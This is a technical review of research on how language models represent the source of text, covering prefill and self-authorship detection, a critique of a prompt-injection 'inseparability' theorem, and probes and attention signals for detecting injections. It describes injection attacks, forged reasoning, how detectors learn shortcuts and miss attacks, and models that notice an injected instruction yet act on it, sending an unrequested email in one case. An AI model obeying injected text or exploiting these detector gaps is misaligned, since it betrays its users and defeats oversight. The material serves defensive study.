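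Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states of the sentence before the answer. To make the vector, he took the hidden state just before a reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. At suitable layers and strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 disavowed the word less often, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

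The experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disavowals, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. The effect peaked slightly past the middle layer. Adding the vector to the later question instead had no similar effect, so the model wasn't agreeing just because the concept was active when it replied.

Lindsey infers that the model checks the word against what it had earlier been about to say. The vector may instead have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, leading the model to work out afresh that "bread" was a reasonable answer. The models could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't overwritten the text, but it could have changed what they associated with the sentence. Lindsey allows for a range of mechanisms between recomputing the answer from the text and consulting a stored prediction.

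He also cautions that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, that models never encounter such injections in training, and that the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended word. The paper calls the ability highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 was asked whether it noticed an injected concept, and it detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials under the best settings. It never falsely reported one in 100 trials without an injection.

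### Checking an answer against the request

A later experiment changed the model's record of the prompt instead of adding a concept vector. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food", and started its answer for it with words about a specific choice, such as haggis. They asked the model to finish the answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

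The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request, which later tokens read through attention, with those from a request that named the topic, such as "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model appears to make the comparison only when it has to report.

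The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had written. This happened in all eight topic areas tested, but in three of them only when the researchers made the swap after the answer's first token.

The experiment shows that the verdict depends on whether the answer matches something stored at the prompt. G. and Lindsey describe the stored data as the model's intent, but the experiment doesn't show that it is a memory of the model's own plan, because the swap replaces the record of the request as well as any plan. If the stored request is for haggis, an answer about haggis matches it, whatever the model had been going to write.

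### Two authors under one tag

The same paper also tested whether models process their own text differently when nobody asks about authorship. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers in assistant tags. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of its next-token predictions,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap from other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, the unit of this measure, for models with about 70 billion parameters, and close to zero for those with about 2 billion.

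Low entropy doesn't require the model to represent itself as the author. A model writes the tokens it finds likely, so its own text tends to be easier for it to predict. The researchers found that surprising tokens raise entropy, as does steering along an internal representation of surprise. The verdict on prefills depends on something other than surprise and entropy. The part of the swap in the directions for those two had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

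G. and Lindsey looked for signs of authorship in a model's hidden states by comparing conversations that contained its own assistant turns with conversations in which Qwen-2.5-3B had written the assistant turns. They grouped the hidden states by features such as how surprising each token was, and averaged each group. The averages for the model's own text and for Qwen's text lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, although the same model processed both in the same chat format.

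This is the most direct evidence that authorship can leave a trace when the tag is unchanged. But the other text came from a much smaller model, so the difference may reflect style or quality. The comparison also doesn't show how accurately a probe could identify who wrote a new turn. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trains a probe on averaged hidden states, but to separate human-written from model-written text, not a model's own text from foreign text.

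*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) includes both distinctions, with 400 texts each by Qwen, ChatGPT and people, and reports that Qwen's internal states distinguish them. It compares how much the last hidden state h and the next-token probabilities P reveal about the author y. The model computes P from h alone, so

I(P; y) ≤ I(h; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The hidden state may therefore contain information about authorship that never reaches the output.

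### What models report about edited turns

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models through their behaviour alone. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the assistant's turn, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written everything in that turn. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion's form, and never denied writing text that it had written. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

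When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a 20% detection rate to about 54%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect. Rewording had essentially no consistent effect on whether models returned to their usual preference, which depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against that preference. A model can therefore follow inserted text that it has reported, or move away from inserted text without reporting it.

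The researchers also replaced single assistant turns in public conversations and asked 14 models to spot the replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this score measures how well a model notices a turn that doesn't fit, which is easier than recognising its own writing. Models asked only to continue the conversation almost never mentioned the replacement. Africa, Souly and colleagues had also found spontaneous detection rare in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*.

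Some apparent recognition came from hidden tags that evaluation software had left in certain messages, and removing them changed how often models claimed the text. In a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. PulseAugur's *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds* summarises a test in which ten open-weight models made the opposite mistake, claiming to have intended about 27.3% of prefilled responses.

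### Authorship and the role probe

Training a role probe doesn't teach it to distinguish authorship, because the model being probed wrote none of the training passages. The model's real replies score high on Assistantness, but this doesn't show that the probe detects authorship, since Ye and colleagues didn't compare them with replies from another source in the same tags. They could swap replies between two equally capable models, keep the assistant tags, and train a second probe to identify the author. If Assistantness stayed the same while the second probe succeeded on new conversations, the model's representations would contain information about authorship that the role probe doesn't detect.

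That information might help detect forged reasoning, which had a higher CoTness in gpt-oss-20b than the model's genuine reasoning. But the attack's success suggests that the model, on its own, makes little use of any such signal. Close imitation might also weaken the signal, since Wang and colleagues found that explicit detection fell when the inserted text imitated examples of the target model's own responses.

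Authorship helps less with commands in web pages, because it only separates the model's own text from everyone else's, and the model wrote neither the genuine user request nor the forged one.

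## Distances between trusted and untrusted text, and what can be proved from them

A role probe misses any difference between trusted and untrusted text that lies outside the few hidden-state directions it reads. Researchers can avoid choosing directions by comparing the full distributions of hidden states from the two kinds of text. If the distributions overlap, some hidden states could have come from either source, so no classifier could always identify the source correctly. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build on this idea to argue that training alone can't make today's architectures fully secure against prompt injection.

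### The best possible guess

Let P be the distribution of hidden states that trusted text produces, and Q the distribution for untrusted text. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same region A of the space:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a classifier receives one hidden state, equally likely to come from P or Q, and has to name the source. Whatever rule it uses, there is some region A in which it answers "trusted", and it answers "untrusted" everywhere else. It errs when a trusted state falls outside A or an untrusted one falls inside, so

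error = ½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½(1 − (P(A) − Q(A))).

The best rule picks the region A that maximizes P(A) − Q(A), and that maximum is the TV. The lowest possible error is therefore (1 − TV)/2. A TV of 0.9 gives an error of 5%, and a TV of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The 5% figure assumes that the two sources are equally common. If only one passage in 1,000 were untrusted, a classifier could always answer "trusted" and err 0.1% of the time, while missing every attack. Le Cam's lemma, which *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) sets out, gives a bound that doesn't depend on how common each source is. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. At a TV of 0.9, a detector with 1% false alarms misses at least 9% of untrusted states.

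Pant and colleagues compared token frequencies in public collections of system prompts, many of them leaked, with those in 50,000 user messages from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the two distributions shared 51.7% of their probability, so the TV was 0.483. Given only the lookup vector of one random token, the best classifier would name the wrong collection about 26% of the time.

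For hidden states deeper in the network, TV is very hard to estimate. A few hundred vectors of 4,096 numbers almost never coincide, so some region contains every trusted sample and no untrusted one, and an estimate taken directly from the samples would be 1 even if both sets came from the same distribution. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, point out that such estimates don't reliably approach the true TV, even with more data.

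### Maximum mean discrepancy

Pant and colleagues therefore measured a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Both distances measure how far apart a function's averages under P and Q can be. For TV, the function can take any values between 0 and 1, but for MMD it must vary smoothly, so that nearby hidden states get similar values.

Researchers don't have to search for the function, because a similarity score k, called a kernel, gives the answer directly:

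MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are random trusted states, y and y′ are random untrusted ones, and E is the average. MMD is large when states resemble others from their own source much more than they resemble states from the other source. A common choice of kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how near counts as similar. Many researchers set it from the median distance between all pairs of samples, a rule that Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, describe as widely used but poorly understood in theory.

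### Instruction and user text in Llama 3.1 8B

Pant and colleagues drew 300 sequences from the system prompts and 300 from the user messages and ran them through an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They averaged each sequence's hidden states over all its tokens and computed the MMD between the two sets at five layers.

| Layer | MMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.57–0.64 |
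| 8 | 0.91 | 0.86–0.95 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.93 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.77–0.84 |
| 31 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |

They conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user text in its early-middle layers, then loses some of this separation before the layers that matter most for its decisions. They also state that the distributions overlap substantially at every layer.

The two collections differ in content as well as source. System prompts contain rules, personas and tool descriptions, while UltraChat messages contain questions and requests for text. At layer 0 each token still has its lookup vector, so the MMD of 0.61 there comes entirely from the words the two collections use. Later layers could add differences of topic and genre without representing anyone's authority. Pant and colleagues mention no role tags in their description of the method, so the experiment may not have included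 the signal that is supposed to mark the source.

Averaging over tokens makes the measure insensitive to a short injection in a long text, which is the case that matters most for security. If a web page of 2,000 tokens contains an injected command of 20, the command supplies 1% of the average, so the average would barely change whether or not the command's hidden states resembled a user's. Averaging also smooths out variation between tokens, which can make two collections look more distinct than their individual tokens are. The impossibility argument, by contrast, is about single hidden states, in particular the ones from which the model produces its next action.

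The claim of substantial overlap doesn't follow from the numbers either. Suppose the 300 system prompts formed one tight cluster and the 300 user messages another, with a wide gap between them. Just over half of all pairs would then have one member in each cluster, so the median distance would be the width of the gap. With the kernel above, two states from the same cluster would have a similarity of about 1, and two from different clusters e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The MMD would be

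√(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61) ≈ 0.89,

slightly less than the 0.91 measured at layer 8, although the clusters don't overlap at all. Garreau and colleagues describe other versions of the median rule, which would put this figure at 1.12 or 1.31, and Pant and colleagues don't specify theirs. But no version would turn a lower score into proof of overlap.

Suppose, as a simpler example, that a hidden state is a whole number below 1,000, and that trusted text always produces even numbers and untrusted text always produces odd ones. The TV is 1, and a classifier that checks whether the number is even is always right. But a smooth function has almost the same average over the even numbers as over the odd ones, so the MMD with the median rule is below 0.01. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove more generally that clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero if they differ only in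 fine detail.

A large MMD guarantees a large TV. Schölpple and Steinwart (2023), in *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?*, give the general inequality and note that a small MMD does not guarantee a small TV. For the kernel above, MMD is at most √2 times TV. Taken at face value, the MMD of 0.91 at layer 8 therefore implies a TV of at least 0.64, so the best classifier of the averaged states would err at most 18% of the time, and its error could be zero. Pant and colleagues need evidence that the error can't be zero, but MMD only gives an upper bound on it.

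The decline after layer 8 is also hard to interpret. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the previous layer, so the full set of states can't gain information about the source in later layers. Yet the MMD rose between layers 0 and 8, so it depends on how the states are arranged as well as on the information they contain. Its later fall may also reflect a change in arrangement rather than a loss of information.

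A more relevant measurement would put the same passages in user tags and in tool tags, as the role probes' training text does, and compare individual tokens without averaging. A second measurement could compare injected commands with genuine user requests that have the same wording. Since the words would be identical, any distance would come from the tags and the surrounding context.

### The inseparability theorem

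Pant and colleagues define the security they consider unattainable as Semantic-Faithful Control. Let s be the trusted instructions and u the untrusted text. Let C(s, u) be the model's probabilities for its control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. If u and u′ have the same meaning, the definition requires

C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

A model may refuse a request because of what it asks for, but if it refuses the request in plain English, it must also refuse it in encoded form. The theorem states that, under three premises, nothing inside the shared network can guarantee this for every input.

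One premise is that untrusted text reaches the point of decision. Attention builds the hidden state there as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, which splits into

Σ_trusted αⱼVhⱼ + Σ_untrusted αⱼVhⱼ,

where αⱼ is the weight on token j and V is a learned matrix. The premise holds whenever untrusted tokens have any weight. It's easy to accept, because a model that gave them none couldn't answer questions or summarize web pages.

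The argument also assumes that the model can recover a text's source only from shared representations, with an error of at least (1 − TV)/2. For lookup vectors this error is above zero, because both kinds of text use many of the same words. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, 65.7% of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages. But the model's decisions depend on later hidden states, which context has already changed. For those, Pant and colleagues simply assume that the trusted and untrusted distributions overlap. They argue that complete separation would leave the model unable to process user text in the same space as instructions. But two distributions can be completely separate within the same space. Even and odd numbers, for example, have no values in common, but they lie on the same line and any function of a number can be applied to both.

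The remaining premise is that correct behaviour on the examples used in training and testing doesn't logically guarantee correct behaviour on the next one. A request can be paraphrased, translated, reformatted or encoded in practically endless ways, and developers can train and test on only finitely many of them.

Pant and colleagues exempt architectures that enforce separation by design. These include models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models that block attention from untrusted text to the computation that controls actions, and systems in which software outside the model authorises each tool call. They also exempt models that attach an unalterable source label to every token's vector, and name ASIDE as an early example. This last exemption is hard to reconcile with their argument. The label identifies the source with certainty, but untrusted text is still an input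 to the decision, and the model still has to learn how to use the label from a finite number of examples.

Semantic-Faithful Control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An agent that obeyed every command in every web page, regardless of how the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the definition, and so would a model that refused everything. The theorem's corollary, that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, therefore needs a further argument.

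The behavioural test that accompanies the theorem gives it little support. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and both models refused every time. The injected text did change the length and phrasing of the refusals, but they acknowledge that this doesn't violate their definition. They attribute Llama's resistance to training added on top of the same internal geometry as Mistral's, yet they report MMD values only for Llama.

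### Hidden states that determine the prompt

A theorem from October 2025 bears directly on the assumption of overlap. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. If r(s) is that hidden state for a prompt s, then

s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one, for standard transformers with smooth components, random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. A function with this property is called injective.

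Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights. Because every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Randomly chosen weights fall in the zero-volume set with probability zero. A training step changes the distribution of possible weights but can't move any probability into that set.

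They also searched for collisions directly among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model or layer they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 at layer 1 and 0.620 at the last layer, both far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

If a token's hidden state determines all the text up to that token, it also determines the role tag. The total variation (TV) distance between trusted and untrusted states would then equal the TV distance between the texts, tags included. If the provider's software stops outsiders from inserting real tags, the same text up to a token can't be both user text and tool text, so the TV distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. For such systems, the assumption of overlap would be false in the idealised mathematics. Pant and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion partly because they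 treat role markers as tokens that an attacker can also type, which is right only for systems that don't convert typed markers into ordinary text.

The result can't recover a source that the input never recorded. If a user pastes in a stranger's email without saying so, the string is the same as if the user had written it, and so are the hidden states. Rounding can also give different prompts the same hidden state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no such collisions in tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. In longer prompts, the hardest pairs to separate were also less far apart in the hidden space per differing token. This could matter for a role tag thousands of tokens back, although von Strauss didn't test role tags.

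Information can be present in a hidden state without the model using it. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the information is there with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces a matching state, then moves on to the next token. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error, taking about nine minutes per prompt on average. A model doesn't run a search like this when it processes a command. Its later layers apply fixed, learned functions, which may respond strongly to user-like style and hardly at all to the small difference that the tag made.

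Injectivity is therefore compatible with role confusion. If it holds, some classifier could very likely identify the role tag from the hidden states, but it might be far too complicated to train. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-2, where each set of hidden states comes from exactly one input, but computing that input efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues write that a probe's failure isn't due to missing information.

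### What finite training can guarantee

The premise about training is the part of the argument that holds. However many attacks a model handles correctly in testing, it may still fail on the next one. Developers who need a guarantee have to get it from something other than test results, such as a proof about the weights or a restriction that applies whatever the model outputs.

The last step of the proof by Pant and colleagues doesn't follow from what they have shown. They show that training can't guarantee equal treatment of a new encoding, and then write that equal treatment fails for that encoding. But a model might treat the new encoding equally without a guarantee, just as a program that learned addition from a finite list of sums might get every other sum right, even if nobody could establish this from the list. A model might therefore learn to separate injected text from genuine role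 text in every case it will ever meet. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and it gives no estimate of how often a trained model would fail.

The missing guarantee is more serious with attackers than with random inputs, because attackers search for the cases that training missed. Pant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which an automated search found apparently meaningless strings that made several safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. The theorem does not settle whether every trained model must have gaps that such a search could find, which is an empirical question.

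## Detecting injections from internal signals

A defender who can read a model's hidden states could compare each passage's role scores with its tag and flag text in a tool tag that scores as user text. This detector would work best on a model that confuses roles, because the confusion produces the mismatch it detects.

Most published detectors ignore the tag and look for some other trace of an attack. They may catch injections whether or not the model confuses roles, so their success is weaker evidence about how the model represents the source of a text.

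### What each detector reads

In *PIShield* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues train a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt. They take the hidden state from a single layer, chosen because clean and injected prompts separate well there.

Attention Tracker reads attention weights instead of hidden states. Each attention step has several parallel units called heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. In *Attention Tracker* (2024), Hung and colleagues found that during an attack some heads shift weight from the trusted instruction to the injected one. They identify these heads with a trivial instruction and 30 machine-written sentences. For each selected head, the share of attention that stays on the trusted text is

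focus = A(trusted) / (A(trusted) + A(untrusted)),

where A is the total weight on a passage. If a head puts 0.30 on the user's task and 0.10 on a web page, its focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses the two weights, focus falls to 0.25. The detector's score is 1 minus the average focus.

Role scores can serve as a detector if the defender averages the probability of a trusted role over the untrusted tokens.

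Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained an "exposure probe" to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection, regardless of whether the model goes on to obey it. The probe reads the hidden state at the start of the assistant's turn, before the model writes anything. They trained it on eight combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt from AgentDojo, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly too favourable because they chose each model's layer by its score on the test set.

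The Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into words that the model is disposed to say later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final-layer state at that token and every later token t′, then average over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts:

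J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because J_ℓ is averaged over many contexts, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to output it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, gives an example in which "injection" and "fake" appeared while Claude read search results that contained an injection. But "fake" also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model had recognised a test. A detector that relies on this word might therefore respond to artificial test material in general.

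### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared all five signals in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Both work for Operant AI, which sells security for AI systems. They tested the signals on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls for each model.

Another language model judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. By this count, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey calculated two AUROCs for each detector, one comparing successful attacks with the controls and one comparing failed attacks with the same controls. They didn't train any detector on the outcomes.

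| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role score (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The margins of error are at most about 0.03. On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens detected failed attacks better, while the other three detected successful attacks better. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the lens detect the model's recognition of an attack, which may help it refuse. They think the other detectors pick up something closer to the attack's influence on the response.

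The wording of the attacks could produce the same pattern. One failed attack in the collection is an open demand for the hidden system prompt and an end to all safety rules. Such an attack is easy to recognise, and developers train models to refuse it. A request placed inside a support ticket is harder to spot and may be more likely to work. PIShield would then do better on failed attacks even if the signal it uses did not contribute to the refusal. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source and attack type may explain some of the differences.

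To collect successful attacks, they also replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, which end with an added passage that gives the injected instruction more authority. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. A detector that responded to the added passage would therefore detect successful attacks better than failed ones, mainly on Gemma. The exposure probe shows this pattern, with an AUROC 0.24 higher for successes than for failures on Gemma but only 0.06 higher on Qwen. Attention Tracker's AUROC is about 0.25 higher for successes on both models, so the added passage is unlikely to explain that difference.

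Attention Tracker's result has a plausible mechanism, because a model must use information from an injected instruction to carry it out. But a model must also attend to a document to summarise it, so the detector depends on heads that behave differently in the two cases. Longer documents may also draw more attention because they have more tokens.

The role score in this comparison doesn't test the mismatch that Ye and colleagues described. Gupta and Tembey put the external text inside the user message, under a heading and without a tool tag, so high Userness would have been correct. They measured Systemness instead, averaged over up to 16 tokens of the external text. If Systemness depends on position in these models as it does in gpt-oss-20b, external text that was shorter or followed a shorter task could score higher because of its position alone. The random-token probe by Edelman and colleagues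 is a closer test of the mismatch because it was trained on real tool tags.

The other methods changed too. The exposure probe was trained on agents' tool results in AgentDojo, but here it classified single prompts without tool results. The Jacobian lens needed an additional classifier. That classifier also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so this version can't block a response before it begins. The table therefore compares these adaptations and doesn't establish which original method is best.

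### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

A model may still obey an injection that a detector can reliably find. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Qin and colleagues, *BASIS* (2026), in which a probe for the presence of an injection reached an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. Among the attacks alone, the same probe's score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which ones would succeed. A probe trained to predict success averaged 0.953, so the hidden states contained information about the outcome that the presence probe mostly did not capture.

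Dong and colleagues looked at what Qwen3-8B did after an injection that their probe had detected. They took 634 such turns from difficult banking and travel scenarios and had GPT-5.4 classify the model's reasoning and next action:

| Reasoning and action | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Recognises the risk, but takes no effective defensive action | 47.0% |
| Doesn't discuss the risk | 30.9% |
| Recognises the risk and acts safely | 22.1% |

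The 47.0% includes actions that merely prepared for the injected task or moved it forward, and GPT-5.4 received only one turn at a time, so the figure isn't a rate of completed attacks.

Misperception alone does not easily explain turns in which a model writes that a tool result contains a suspicious instruction and then acts on it. The model has at least partly identified the source, so its behavior looks like disobedience. When the model doesn't mention the risk, either explanation is possible, because it may have missed the injection or registered it without using that information.

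Dong and colleagues also asked the models directly, by placing a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and measuring the probability of each answer. Qwen3-8B had the highest attack success rate of the eight models, 24.1%, but its answers still identified injections with an AUROC of 0.947 when the question was whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond.

This doesn't show that the model had made that distinction before the question, which specifies what to look for. The AUROC also covers both failed and successful attacks, so repeating the analysis on successful attacks alone would be a stronger test of misperception.

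The result is also compatible with the high Userness that Ye and colleagues measured in injected commands. Their role probes are applied to the command's own tokens, while the exposure probe is applied to the start of the assistant's turn. The hidden states at the command's tokens could resemble those of user text, while a later hidden state encodes that the tool result contained an instruction. Researchers could check this by applying both probes to the same attacks.

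Dong and colleagues tried to make the model act on the signal. When their probe's score passed 0.5, they began the model's reasoning with a short statement that the tool content might contain an injected task and that the model must not carry it out. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b.

Inserting the passage on every turn reduced attack success by almost the same amount, to 3.6% and 7.0%. The protection therefore came from the passage, while the probe made it less disruptive to harmless tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of those tasks with the probe and 54.3% when the passage appeared on every turn. The defence also relies on the same trust that forged reasoning exploits.

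Dong and colleagues found 108 attacks that succeeded even after the inserted warning, among 4,260 defended runs. In its reasoning during one of these attacks, the model restated the user's request for a restaurant in Paris and chose a suitable one, but it then sent an email that the user hadn't asked for.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe can achieve a high AUROC by learning something that merely accompanies the attacks in its training data. Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 examples of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. Six datasets contained only malicious examples and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could often give the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from.

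A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with 89.1% accuracy using the hidden states, and with 96.6% accuracy using features that another network extracted from those states.

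Those results show that the shortcut was available, but not how much of the drop it caused. Fomin identified 14 of the extracted features as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. The held-out score also combines the outputs of separately trained probes. If the probes' output scales differ, the combined AUROC will be lower even when each probe ranks its own examples well.

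The probe for Qwen-3.5-2B had an AUROC of 0.998 in the usual test, but at its fixed threshold it detected none of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of injections in tool results that the probes hadn't seen in training. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found a simpler shortcut in an agent that reads screenshots. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish ordinary screenshots from ones with a malicious banner, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour.

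| Banner | AUROC against ordinary screenshots | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish about the same as attacks, so most of its success came from detecting a banner with text. The 0.718 result is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning. But the test set had only 20 browsing sessions, the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish was 0.327 to 0.647, and the harmless banners used only five different instructions.

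For injections in text, Li and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that received only four numbers, including the step's position in the session and the prompt's length. The classifier scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 or 0.771, depending on where the injection appeared. The perfect score is an artefact of the test, because one of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and a clean copy of it. That difference was always zero for clean prompts, and a real monitor has no clean copy to compare with.

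In a second comparison, which is stronger evidence against the probes, Li and colleagues inserted harmless text about as long as the malicious text. The probes scored the harmless text as more attack-like in 70% and 85% of the sessions, so they had apparently learned to detect insertions rather than attacks.

Dong and colleagues address part of this concern. The gap between training and test performance narrowed as they added training examples. Their Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks without further training, so it can't be succeeding just by recognizing AgentDojo. But it could still rely on a cue common to many injections, such as a passage that doesn't belong in a bank record. Running the probe on harmless passages that are equally out of place would test this.

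It would also be useful to test detectors on tool results containing instructions that the agent should follow. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from a landlord and do what it says. A detector that responds to any instruction in a tool result would flag the landlord's instructions as well as injected ones. *PIShield* acknowledges that legitimate instructions in data can cause false alarms. To separate the two, a detector needs information about what the user authorised, which neither the tool tag nor the style of the text provides.

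### From a good score to a usable alarm

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a working detector uses one threshold, and the share of its alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. With a strict threshold, Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 53.1% of injections in external data and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless inputs. If an agent opened 100,000 documents a day and 100 of them contained an injection, the probe would catch about 53 of those and raise about 3,700 false alarms, so about one alarm in 70 would be real.

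The false-alarm rate also varies with the kind of text. With a looser threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one collection of questions and instructions, but 17.4% of ordinary emails from the Enron archive. At that rate, an email assistant that used the probe would often stop at harmless messages.

Even the highest AUROCs in Gupta and Tembey's comparison may be too low for reliable detection. If the scores of attacks and controls both followed bell curves of the same width, Attention Tracker, with an AUROC of 0.949, would catch about half of successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The role score, with 0.822, would catch about 15%. The real figures could be higher or lower, depending on how the scores are actually distributed.

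A detector moved to a new setting may also need a new threshold. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests whether Attention Tracker's heads and threshold carry over to realistic agents, and proposes a trained linear classifier in place of the single threshold. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the system does when it flags an injection. Blocking a document can stop the user's task, while adding a warning to the model's reasoning, as Dong and colleagues did, usually disrupts the task less.

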